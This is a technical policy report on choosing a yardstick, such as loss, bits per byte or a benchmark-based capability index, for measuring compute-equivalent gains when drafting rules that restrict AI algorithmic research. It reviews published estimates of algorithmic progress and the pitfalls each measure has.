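Researchers have also estimated how quickly all techniques together reduce the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used the perplexity of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on two long-established text collections, WikiText and Penn Treebank, and left out post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a capability index that combines 38 benchmarks. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, December 2025) used a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

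| Yardstick | Yearly fall in compute needed | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | About 3× | 1.5× to 64× (90% interval) |
| Epoch AI's capability index | About 6× | 1× to 50× across three model families |
| Artificial Analysis index | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× (Scher's 80% interval for a best guess of 20×) |

The interval for perplexity comes from the published version of *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which puts the halving time between about 2 and 22 months. The preprint gave a narrower range of 5 to 14 months.

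These rates affect how strict a threshold looks. If compute needs fall by 3× a year, a technique with a CEG of 2 equals between seven and eight months of the field's progress. At 6× a year it equals less than five months, and at 60× about two. Drafters who choose 2× because it sounds large should check how long the field takes to achieve that gain on their yardstick.

The perplexity estimate implies that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for that gain by testing important innovations separately. Their small-scale experiments accounted for less than 10×, and adding estimates from other papers brought the total to less than 100×. They attribute most of the remaining gap to the switch from LSTMs to transformers and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text, both of which help more as compute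 grows.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* gives the example of an imaginary field that adopts the transformer in 2018 and invents nothing afterwards. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times as large at the scale of 2025 as it was at the scale of 2018, training bigger models would look like a further tenfold improvement in algorithms.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that gains overlap. The improvements they tested gave a combined gain of 7.9×, whereas multiplying the separate gains would predict 21.7×. An agency that multiplies the CEGs of small permitted improvements could therefore overstate the total drift.

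Another objection, a statistical one, is that the 2024 model treats every developer as having equally good methods at any given date. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 article by Anson Ho, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. Ho, who led the 2024 study, calls the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

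Ho and colleagues used only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, to estimate how the capability index rises with compute. One family gives a rate of 4× a year and another gives 20×. On the same index, estimating the effect of compute from all the available models lowered the rate to about 3×, and a simple regression raised it to about 20×. The choice of method can therefore change the rate more than the choice between perplexity and this index does, so differences in yardstick don't explain all the disagreement in the table.

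Scher estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a level of ability falls once somebody has reached it, which is a somewhat different quantity. For each of several scores on the index, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The median rate was 16× a year, and an average weighted by Scher's own judgement was close to 60×. At one score the line implied a fall of 30,000× a year. Results like that can arise when two similar models come out close together. For example, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

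Scher's method also counts gains that depend on a larger model. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher, and the usual compute figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance on 3% of the training compute. Someone worried about a secret project should probably count such gains, because a halt on new training would leave many large models available as teachers. But gains from distillation are weak evidence of how fast the most capable models could improve. Ho's own best guess for the field, including post-training, is 10× a year, with a range of 2× to 50×.

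Measured rates of improvement can differ even within one benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) studied the cost of running models, which is separate from training compute. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell by 31× a year, while the price for the lowest band fell by only 1.7×. Naming a benchmark without a score or a reference scale can therefore leave the measured rate largely undecided.

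### Why the multiples disagree

Some techniques are narrow. A calculator helps with arithmetic but not translation, so Toolformer should have different CEGs on the two, however well they are measured. Reasoning training is broader but also uneven. Ho and Berg suspect that it helps most where a program can check the answer, which gives a clear training signal, and where developers have put in the most effort. They are cautious about this explanation because reasoning models also did well on AidanBench, which asks for creative, open-ended answers.

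The relative performance of whole models also varies between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on an index of mathematics benchmarks, but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Whoever writes a research rule has to decide which of these abilities matter, and an average would hide the difference.

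In other cases the technique helps about as much on both tests, but the reference curves have different slopes. Davidson and colleagues' figures for LATS, a method for running a language model as an agent, illustrate the effect of slope. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, LATS scored 71 and an older agent method scored 32. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which they estimate at ten times the compute, had added 15 points. The 39-point gain was therefore equivalent to increasing compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400×. If tenfold compute had added 30 points, the same gain would have been equivalent to only 20×. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate very uncertain because the slope is based on just two models.

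The slope also causes much of the uncertainty in the capability-index rate. On that index, a rise of *g* points is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(*g*/*k*), where *k* is the slope. A rise of 0.3 points, roughly the yearly improvement at fixed compute, is equivalent to about 4.5× the compute at the Llama 2 models' slope (0.20) and about 12× at the Llama 3.1 models' slope (0.12).

The effects of narrowness and slope can be hard to separate. With the PaLM models, chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, had a CEG of about 9 on school mathematics and over 67 on a puzzle about joining letters. Davidson and colleagues found CEGs between 1.2 and 2 on seven other tests with a different family of models. They attributed the difference partly to the tests, which involved less mathematics and symbol manipulation, and partly to the poor training of the large PaLM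 models, which had inflated the first figures. Evaluators can make such cases easier to judge by publishing the raw gain in points and the slope next to every CEG. If two tests show similar gains in points but very different multiples, the slope is probably causing the difference.

A high CEG can also come from contamination, the leaking of test questions or answers into the training data. Contamination can lower loss too. *Parameter Golf* (2026) analyses nearly 1,500 entries to a competition in training small language models, comparing the average loss of entries that used each technique with that of entries that didn't. It excludes 48 entries with suspiciously low losses because their models had probably seen the test text. Keeping them would have inflated the apparent gain of every technique they used.

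Even when no test data leaks, developers can inflate a score by training on material that closely resembles the test. The InstructGPT figure of 3,900 is partly inflated in this way. Ho thinks that training aimed at benchmarks makes estimates of the field's progress only slightly too high, because some of the improvement carries over to other tasks.

The most direct check is to recalculate the CEG on new questions of the same type and difficulty, written after both models have finished training. If the gain falls sharply, it came largely from contamination or from training aimed at the test. If it holds on the new questions but disappears in other subjects, the technique is narrow. The baseline model needs the same check, because if it has memorised the answers, a new technique has little room to improve on it, which can make a real gain look negligible.

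## Using loss or perplexity as the yardstick

Loss is the easiest yardstick to define and takes the least work to set up. Any held-out text can serve as the test, so nobody has to write questions or mark answers. The model predicts every token (a word or fragment of a word), so 5,000 passages of 2,000 tokens each give ten million predictions to average. Predictions within a passage are not independent, but the average is still much less noisy than a score on 1,000 questions.

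Loss also works on models so weak that they would just be guessing on most benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues used it to rank changes to a small transformer. Different schedules for the learning rate (how strongly each training step adjusts the model) made almost no difference, new activation functions and position encodings helped slightly, and normalisation helped more, though by less than 2×. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) gives another example with Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. Mamba never beat guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, but its loss on the correct answers fell along a smooth curve.

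### How closely ability follows loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that loss tracks ability. The team trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on different amounts of the same English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 tasks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they were small with a lot of training or large with less. On TriviaQA, a quiz about facts, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996, where −1 would mean that a lower loss always came with a higher score. The correlation was weaker on the multiple-choice exam questions of MMLU, at −0.804.

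It was weaker on MMLU because scores there stayed at the guessing level of 25% until the loss fell to about 2.2. Scores on school mathematics problems showed a similar threshold. A technique that lowers the loss from 2.4 to 2.3 could therefore have a large CEG, measured by loss, without improving either score. Counting such a technique is arguably an advantage for a rule meant to protect a compute cap, since the technique would still bring a larger model to the threshold sooner.

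Du and colleagues kept the training text, the tokenizer and the network design fixed, and they warn that losses from models trained on different text are not directly comparable. Anyone applying a rule on research has to judge changes to all three.

### Tokenizers and bits per byte

A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens. Some tokenizers cut "unbelievable" into three pieces and others keep it whole. Longer tokens are harder to predict, but the same text contains fewer of them, so changing the tokenizer can raise the loss per token even if the model predicts the text better overall.

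The usual remedy is to divide the total error by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store characters, because that length doesn't depend on the tokenizer. If a text of *N* bytes becomes *T* tokens and the loss per token is *L*, then

bits per byte = (*L* × *T*) / (*N* × ln 2)

Dividing by ln 2 converts natural logarithms to bits. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte passage:

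| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token | 2.40 | 2.90 |
| Perplexity | 11.0 | 18.2 |
| Total error | 600 | 580 |
| Bits per byte | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Model B is the better predictor, even though its per-token loss and perplexity are much worse. If two models share a tokenizer, converting to bits per byte multiplies every loss by the same constant, including the irreducible loss, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) doesn't change. Drafters can therefore specify bits per byte from the start with no disadvantage.

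Without it, we couldn't use the rule to judge research on tokenizers. It is unclear how much such research is worth. Gundlach and colleagues found an estimate of 1.68× in the literature but considered it too uncertain to include in their totals. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the estimate comes from comparing good practice with applying an English-only tokenizer to many languages, which nobody would do.

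### Which text to hold out

The choice of text is harder to correct for. Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied how loss on one text relates to loss on another across over 6,000 saved versions of models. Changing the training text shifted that relation substantially. The tokenizer and network design made little difference to it, and model size and optimiser settings made almost none.

Their results for three Mamba models of the same size show how much. Each model had been trained on about eight billion tokens from one source: FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), The Pile (a mixture that includes papers and code) or C4 (general web pages). The last column gives the average loss on the correct answers to five sets of test questions.

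| Training text | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on The Pile | Loss on C4 | Average over five texts | Loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 4.02 | 3.66 | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| The Pile | 3.32 | 2.75 | 3.70 | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| C4 | 3.31 | 4.13 | 3.17 | 3.61 | 4.75 |

Each model best predicts text like its training data. Suppose the baseline recipe trains on The Pile and a researcher proposes switching to FineWeb-Edu. On held-out text from The Pile, the switch raises the loss from 2.75 to 4.02, so the CEG is far below 1 and the rule permits the research. On held-out text from FineWeb-Edu, the switch lowers the loss from 3.32 to 2.90, which is probably enough to put the CEG above any threshold.

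On C4, which neither model trained on, the two models have almost the same loss, 3.70 and 3.66, although the model trained on FineWeb-Edu does far better on the test questions. When loss is averaged over five texts, the model trained on The Pile even comes out ahead. Loss on neutral text would therefore miss most of the improvement from FineWeb-Edu, which fits the suspicion in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that better data improves benchmark scores but not perplexity.

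Drafters could require both recipes to use the same training data. This would make comparisons of network designs and optimisers much fairer, but the rule would no longer cover research on data. Even with the same data, two models with equal loss can differ on other tests. A Mamba and a Llama model (a standard transformer) both reached a loss of 2.90 on FineWeb-Edu, but on the easier set of ARC science questions, Mamba's loss on the correct answers was 5.27 and Llama's was 5.73.

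### Equal loss, unequal ability

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, tested whether loss determines ability in a controlled setting. They generated artificial text from known rules, so they could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach, and trained models until they came close to it. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations to measure how much the model had learned about the structure of the text. On three kinds of text, larger models scored 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points higher than smaller models with almost the same loss.

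Liu and colleagues found that the training method mattered too. They trained one model normally and an identical one with an extra objective designed to spoil its later performance. The losses were 3.204 and 3.206, but on one task the normal model scored 89.9% and the spoiled one 83.1%, so equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability. The result may exaggerate the problem for real systems, because the effect was strongest at the lowest possible loss and, as Du and colleagues point out, today's language models are far from that point.

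Developers of real models have nonetheless run into similar mismatches. In *GLM-4.5* (2025), the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University report giving their model 2.5 times the usual number of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that relate words to one another. This did not improve the training loss, but it consistently improved scores on reasoning benchmarks. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a wide model of 64 layers with a narrow one of 256. The wide model had a clearly lower loss but slightly worse benchmark scores. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026), a paper on models that choose the order of their layers as they run, describes higher loss with strong task performance as common among models that reason internally before producing a word.

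These cases suggest that extra steps of computation per word help reasoning more than prediction. That would make sense, since most words in ordinary text can be predicted without reasoning. If so, a loss-based rule would underrate research on deeper networks, possibly by a lot. None of these three works converts the difference into a compute multiple.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Loss can also be misleading in the other direction for mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, but use only a few at a time, so adding experts gives a model more parameters with almost no extra compute.

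*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) found that the extra parameters in a mixture-of-experts model mostly help with memorisation. On a task of memorising a phone book, a mixture-of-experts model that used 42 million parameters at a time beat an ordinary model with ten times as many. Adding experts barely helped with finding the shortest path through a network of 50 points. Among models trained on real text and matched for perplexity, the mixture-of-experts models recalled more facts than ordinary models and were about equally good at reasoning. In that experiment, loss reflected the gain in reasoning about right but understated the gain in knowledge.

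A later experiment is less favourable to using loss as the yardstick. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens. As they added experts while keeping the number used for each token fixed, loss on held-out text kept falling and scores on factual questions kept rising. Scores on GSM8K's school mathematics problems rose at first and then fell. Past that point, adding experts has a CEG above 1 on loss but below 1 on mathematics. Programming tests showed the same pattern in the larger models.

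Nakamura and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to each model and, separately, took a majority vote over 128 of its attempts at every problem. Both methods raised the scores, but models with too many experts still did worse.

The likely cause is a shortage of data. With a fixed amount of text, each expert gets less training as the number of experts grows, and mathematics scores peaked at around 20 tokens per parameter. Nakamura and colleagues expect that more text could move the peak towards larger numbers of experts. Repeating the same text is a poor substitute. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that repetition harms mixture-of-experts models sooner than ordinary ones, and that this effect grows with total parameter count. The CEG of such a design therefore depends on how much fresh text the test allows, which the drafters would have to specify.

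### Training that makes a model harder to adapt

A model with a lower loss can even perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better on every task than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on several standard benchmarks, roughly level with a version trained on half as much text.

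To find out why, they trained much smaller models and added random noise to their parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the same amount of noise raised its perplexity. Eventually this growing fragility outweighed the benefit of further training.

This failure is probably less serious for a research rule than it sounds. OLMo-1B was trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter, some 150 times the ratio usually considered compute-optimal, whereas evaluators who follow the standard CEG method would use compute-optimal runs. Springer and colleagues also saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

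Ordinary training settings can cause a similar reversal. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small during training. For one billion-parameter model, the lowest setting gave the lowest loss, 2.6088. The two higher settings gave losses of 2.6208 and 2.7064, but after fine-tuning, both of those models did noticeably better on reasoning tasks than the lowest-setting model. On an illustrative reference curve with an irreducible loss of 1.9 and an exponent of 0.05, the rise to 2.7064 is a CEG of about 0.08. Judged by loss, the change wastes more than nine-tenths of the compute, although it produced a better final model.

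### Why loss barely registers post-training

Ignoring post-training causes a much larger error than any of these. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers whether or not they resemble anything on the web, so a model that usually got a problem wrong can learn to usually get it right while its predictions of news articles and recipes stay the same.

Fine-tuning a model for a specific task may even make it worse at predicting general text. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned small models on mathematics, code or question answering, the models' perplexity on general web text rose. A rule that measured perplexity on that text would give such fine-tuning a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) below 1.

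Loss also doesn't capture gains from techniques that teach a model to reason or use tools better. Evaluators measure loss by showing the model the true text at every step, so it never writes out its own reasoning, runs a program or looks anything up.

The gains that loss does not capture are large. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that post-training raised the score of SmolLM3, a small open model, from 58.4% to 82.8% on a mathematics test and from 49.6% to 70.5% on an instruction-following test. Some of that improvement may come from training on similar questions, since the post-training data included the training questions for both tests. Ho and Berg's central estimate of the CEG for reasoning models was about 10.

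In 2023 a drafter could have treated this gap as tolerable. The first reasoning models appeared in 2024, and developers now build much of a model's ability after general pre-training. GLM-4.5, for example, was then trained further on code, synthetic reasoning and records of AI agents at work. Its developers next trained separate expert versions for reasoning, agent tasks and conversation, partly by reinforcement learning, and merged their abilities into one model. The share of ability that comes from this later training may keep growing. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which reproduces the whole training process on chess, finds that the best split of compute shifts towards reinforcement learning as the total budget rises.

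The chess experiments also provide the best recent evidence for using loss as the yardstick. The models learned from human games, then from written reasoning, and finally by reinforcement learning on chess problems. Their loss after the first stage predicted how many problems they solved after the last. If this carries over to language, evaluators can use loss to judge a pre-training technique without post-training every model they test. But the prediction also depends on the amount of reinforcement learning and assumes a fixed method. A better reinforcement learning method would raise the final score without changing the pre-training loss.

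For pre-training techniques, there may be another predictor that needs little compute. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) has a model attempt each mathematics problem several times before any reinforcement learning and counts the problems it solves at least once. Models that solve more problems this way generally also score higher after reinforcement learning. However, this measure requires problems with known answers, so it lacks the main convenience of loss.

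### Measuring loss on chosen text

Defenders of loss can reply that evaluators could measure it on correct solutions to mathematics problems, working code or expert answers to scientific questions instead of ordinary web pages.

Measuring loss on correct answers fixes some of these failures. When Nakamura and colleagues measured loss on the reference solutions to GSM8K, it stopped falling and began to rise as they added experts, much as the accuracy results would suggest. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared training texts, loss on correct answers showed an advantage for FineWeb-Edu that loss on C4 had not shown. The measure also stays smooth on tests where small models can only guess. Nakamura and colleagues cite earlier work that used it to predict the accuracy of mid-sized models to within two percentage points.

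Loss works less well for reasoning, because most problems have many correct solutions. A model that solves a problem every time but divides its probability equally among ten correct ways of writing the solution has a total loss of −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, on the reference solution. A model that writes the reference solution one time in five and is otherwise wrong has a loss of −ln 0.2, or about 1.6, so it looks better although it fails 80% of the time. Reinforcement learning could easily produce the first kind of model, since it rewards any solution that reaches the right answer.

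Evaluators could avoid this by measuring loss only on the final answer, such as a single number. But the model would then have to give the answer without working it out, so it couldn't use the skill that reasoning training teaches. If evaluators let it write out its working first, they are in effect running a benchmark, with the extra cost and design choices that involves. Tool use raises the same problem.

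Measuring loss on chosen text also raises again the question of which subjects to include. Loss on mathematics solutions will favour techniques that help with mathematics, so somebody has to decide how much weight to give mathematics against code or biology.

### Which research a loss-based rule would catch

Loss is a good yardstick for optimisers, normalisation and most changes to ordinary transformers, as long as both recipes use the same data and close to compute-optimal training. It can measure the gain from these techniques on small models, using little compute. Loss also works for tokenizers if the rule uses bits per byte.

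For research on training data, whoever picks the held-out text largely decides the result. For mixture-of-experts designs and very deep networks, a change in loss usually shows that the technique has had an effect, but it can give the wrong size or even the wrong direction for that effect. A rule based on loss could therefore restrict a design that makes models worse at mathematics and permit one that makes them better. Measuring loss on correct solutions would reduce these errors, so it seems worth the extra effort for any technique whose CEG on ordinary text is near the threshold.

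Almost all research on reinforcement learning, reasoning training and tool use would remain unrestricted, however low the drafters set the threshold, because its CEG on ordinary text is around 1 or below. This is a serious defect whatever the purpose of the limit. A secret project with a fixed stock of chips could still greatly improve its models through permitted research.

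## Using a broad benchmark suite or capability index as the yardstick

A broad suite would cover much of the research that a loss-based rule misses. Evaluators give the finished model questions, mathematics problems and programming exercises, let it reason and use tools if the rule allows, and score the results. Post-training changes the answers, so it affects the score. On Epoch AI's capability index, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Developers probably put most of their effort into reasoning models after that date, so the difference isn't a clean measure of what reasoning training adds.

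A suite also measures something that people outside the field can judge. A treaty negotiator can read a programming exercise and decide whether it matters, which is hard to do with a loss of 2.39. However, using a suite takes more work and requires many more decisions. A model that has only been pre-trained often can't follow instructions well enough to take a test, so evaluators who want to judge a pre-training technique may first have to give the same post-training to both of the models they are comparing.

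### Averaging the scores

The simplest way to combine tests is a plain average, but the choice of weights can determine whether a rule restricts a technique. Suppose a suite has ten tests, and tenfold compute raises the baseline's average by 10 points. A new technique adds 20 points on the programming test and nothing on the other nine. The average rises by 2 points, so the CEG is 10^(2/10), or about 1.6, and a rule with a 2× threshold permits the technique. If programming instead gets 30% of the weight, and the weighted average still rises by 10 points per tenfold compute, the technique adds 6 points, so its CEG is about 4 and the rule restricts it.

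Even a plain average implicitly gives more weight to tests with a wider spread of scores. A test on which models score from 20% to 90% moves the average far more than one on which they all score between 60% and 65%. Multiple-choice tests add another distortion, because random guessing earns 25% on average when there are four options. Evaluators can correct for this by subtracting the guessing score and dividing by the remaining range, which turns 40% on such a test into 20%.

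Averages also require every model to take every test. If an agency replaces a test that has become too easy with a harder one, the average falls even though the models haven't changed, and the old reference curve no longer applies.

### How a capability index works

Examiners in education face the same problem when students sit different exams. They use item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of the exam and the ability of the student together, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* adapts it to language models. In the version that Ho and colleagues published in 2025, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

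score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *α* is the benchmark's slope and σ is a sigmoid that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point, and it is steep when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard.

In this example, tests A and B both have a slope of 1, and A's difficulty is set at 0. Model X took only test A, model Y took both, and model Z took only test B. The scores in brackets are the formula's predictions for tests a model didn't take.

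| Model | Score on A | Score on B | Average of tests taken | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | (12%) | 50% | 0 |
| Y | 73% | 27% | 50% | 1 |
| Z | (95%) | 73% | 73% | 3 |

Y's 73% on test A puts its ability at 1, since σ(1) is 0.73. Its 27% on test B means that B's difficulty is one unit above Y's ability, at 2. Z's 73% on B puts Z's ability one unit above B's difficulty, at 3. X and Z have no test in common, but each shares a test with Y, so their abilities can still be compared. The plain average would rank X and Y as equals, although Y did much better on the only test they both took.

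The example assumes values for the slopes. If B's slope were 2, the same scores would put B's difficulty at 1.5 and Z's ability at 2. One linking model isn't enough to estimate the slope, so a real index needs several models that took both tests.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They then fitted every ability, difficulty and slope to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Many sets of values fit equally well, because adding the same number to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction. They therefore fixed one benchmark, the common-sense test WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale the original GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI),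 rescales these values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index has no maximum, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

Ho and colleagues agree that ability isn't one number, and they found clear exceptions to the scores a single number predicts. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Still, the single number explained 81% of the variation in scores, on average, for benchmarks with more than 40 results.

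The exceptions to that average are important for a research rule. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index score despite being very capable in its field. A technique that produced such a model would therefore have a low CEG, which suits drafters who want to slow only general progress. Epoch AI also calculates separate scores by domain, including one for cyber abilities. A model with a general score of 155 can have a mathematics score of 160, meaning that it does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. For drafters who also want to cover narrow research, publishing domain scores beside the general one would at least make a narrow gain visible.

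### From ability to compute

Ho and colleagues relate ability to training compute *F* with a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much ability rises each time compute is multiplied by e, and *b* rises as training methods improve. They estimated *k* within families of Llama models that shared a training recipe, because across the whole field compute has grown as methods have improved, and a simple fit can't separate their effects. They excluded distilled models.

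An agency would fit the same line to its baseline recipe. Converting a gain of *g* in ability to a CEG of e^(*g*/*k*) assumes that the gain is the same at every scale, which Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test.

With their average *k* of 0.168, doubling compute adds about 0.12 units of ability, or roughly 3 points on the public scale. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1 a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7, which is 2.8 points wide, and the interval for o1-mini is 5 points wide. An index score compiled from whatever results are available is therefore too imprecise for a 2× threshold.

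Evaluators who run both models on the full list of tests should get a more reliable comparison, because an error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty will push both scores in the same direction. They need to know the uncertainty in the difference between the two scores. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change to Epoch AI's calculations that gives sounder uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons of this kind. With a Bayesian model, a rule could be based on the probability that the CEG exceeds the threshold, which seems more honest than relying on a single figure.

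If both models take every test, though, the problem the index was built to solve largely disappears. An agency that never changes its test list could use a weighted average, which anyone can check with a calculator. The index is worth its complexity when the agency has to replace tests and still wants to compare new results with old ones.

### Small models, irregular curves and noise

The models in these comparisons will be far smaller than the ones the drafters worry about, and small models fail hard tests completely. Ho and colleagues point out that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better. On a multiple-choice test of 500 questions with four options, guessing scores 25% with a standard error of about 1.9 points, so a score of 28% may be due to chance.

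An agency can't simply take its estimates of benchmark difficulty from a public index either. In *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI acknowledges that it covers smaller models less completely because it prioritizes frontier models. Ho and colleagues also suspect that they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since almost every model's score on them is still on the flat part of the curve.

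Scores can change irregularly as models scale, even when a test isn't too hard for the models. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced part of this irregularity to multiple-choice scoring. For example, a small model might give the right answer a probability of 0.30 and its nearest rival 0.25, so it answers correctly. A larger model might give the right answer 0.35 but the rival 0.40, so it answers incorrectly despite giving the right answer a higher probability than the small model did. To predict accuracy, researchers therefore have to predict how the probabilities of specific wrong answers change, as well as that of the right one, and those changes are much less regular.

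In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on how task scores change with scale and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. They also found that small, seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. This is a problem for a rule that relies on one test. Averaging over many tests smooths out some of the irregularity, but it doesn't correct for a test on which larger models do worse.

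Benchmarks also differ in how well they distinguish real improvements from chance variation in training. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman et al., 2025) defines a benchmark's signal as its ability to separate better models from worse ones, and its noise as the random variation in scores between nearby training steps. A benchmark with a spread of 10 points and noise of 1 point is more useful than one with a spread of 20 points and noise of 5. Heineman and colleagues found that decisions based on small experiments were more reliable when the benchmarks had a higher signal-to-noise ratio.

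An agency could adopt their remedies with few extra resources. It could average the scores of several saved versions from the end of a training run and remove the noisiest parts of a benchmark. It could also score a model by the probability it assigns to the correct answer instead of marking answers right or wrong, but this would raise the same problem with written reasoning as using loss.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well small experiments predict the results of larger ones. The team trained models of several sizes on 25 datasets and checked whether the better dataset at a small size was also better at one billion parameters. Experiments with 150-million-parameter models picked the right dataset in about 80% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. That is encouraging for ranking techniques, but a research rule also needs the size of a gain, and one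 wrong ranking in five is a high error rate for a decision that could ban someone's work.

### Saturation and the test setup

A hard test can become easy for models within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 and reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every environment, while the best models scored under 1%, too low to separate them. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

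GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% came from a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to the ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Astra therefore ranks above Fable 5.2 only if adapted setups are accepted.

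A rule that names only "ARC-AGI-3" therefore doesn't specify a yardstick. Two runs of the same model differed by nearly 30 points, and neither involved a new training technique. If a researcher tested a new method on an adapted setup and the agency tested the baseline on the standard one, the calculation would attribute the whole difference to the method. A perfect score causes a second problem because no finite ability produces 100% in the item response formula. Such a score can only show that the ability is above the test's range.

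Thinking time has the same effect. Artificial Analysis, the company whose index MIRI used to estimate the field's progress, ranks Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting first, with a score of 65. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model wrote 275 million tokens over the whole index, against a median of 72.8 million for comparable models, and that each task took 44 minutes and cost $26.54 on average.

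### Anthropic's index and the jump of April 2026

Anthropic has used an index for a decision nearly as consequential as a research ban, and published enough detail to show the weaknesses of such an index. Its policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports on that model's abilities and risks, introduced an internal version of Epoch AI's index to help determine whether AI is speeding up the company's research.

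The internal index draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and on hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models and benchmarks connect the internal and public results, so Anthropic warns against comparing its scores with public ones. It treats each configuration of a model, such as with and without written reasoning, as a separate model. For the trend, it keeps only each model's best configuration and excludes models that didn't set a new record, which leaves few points.

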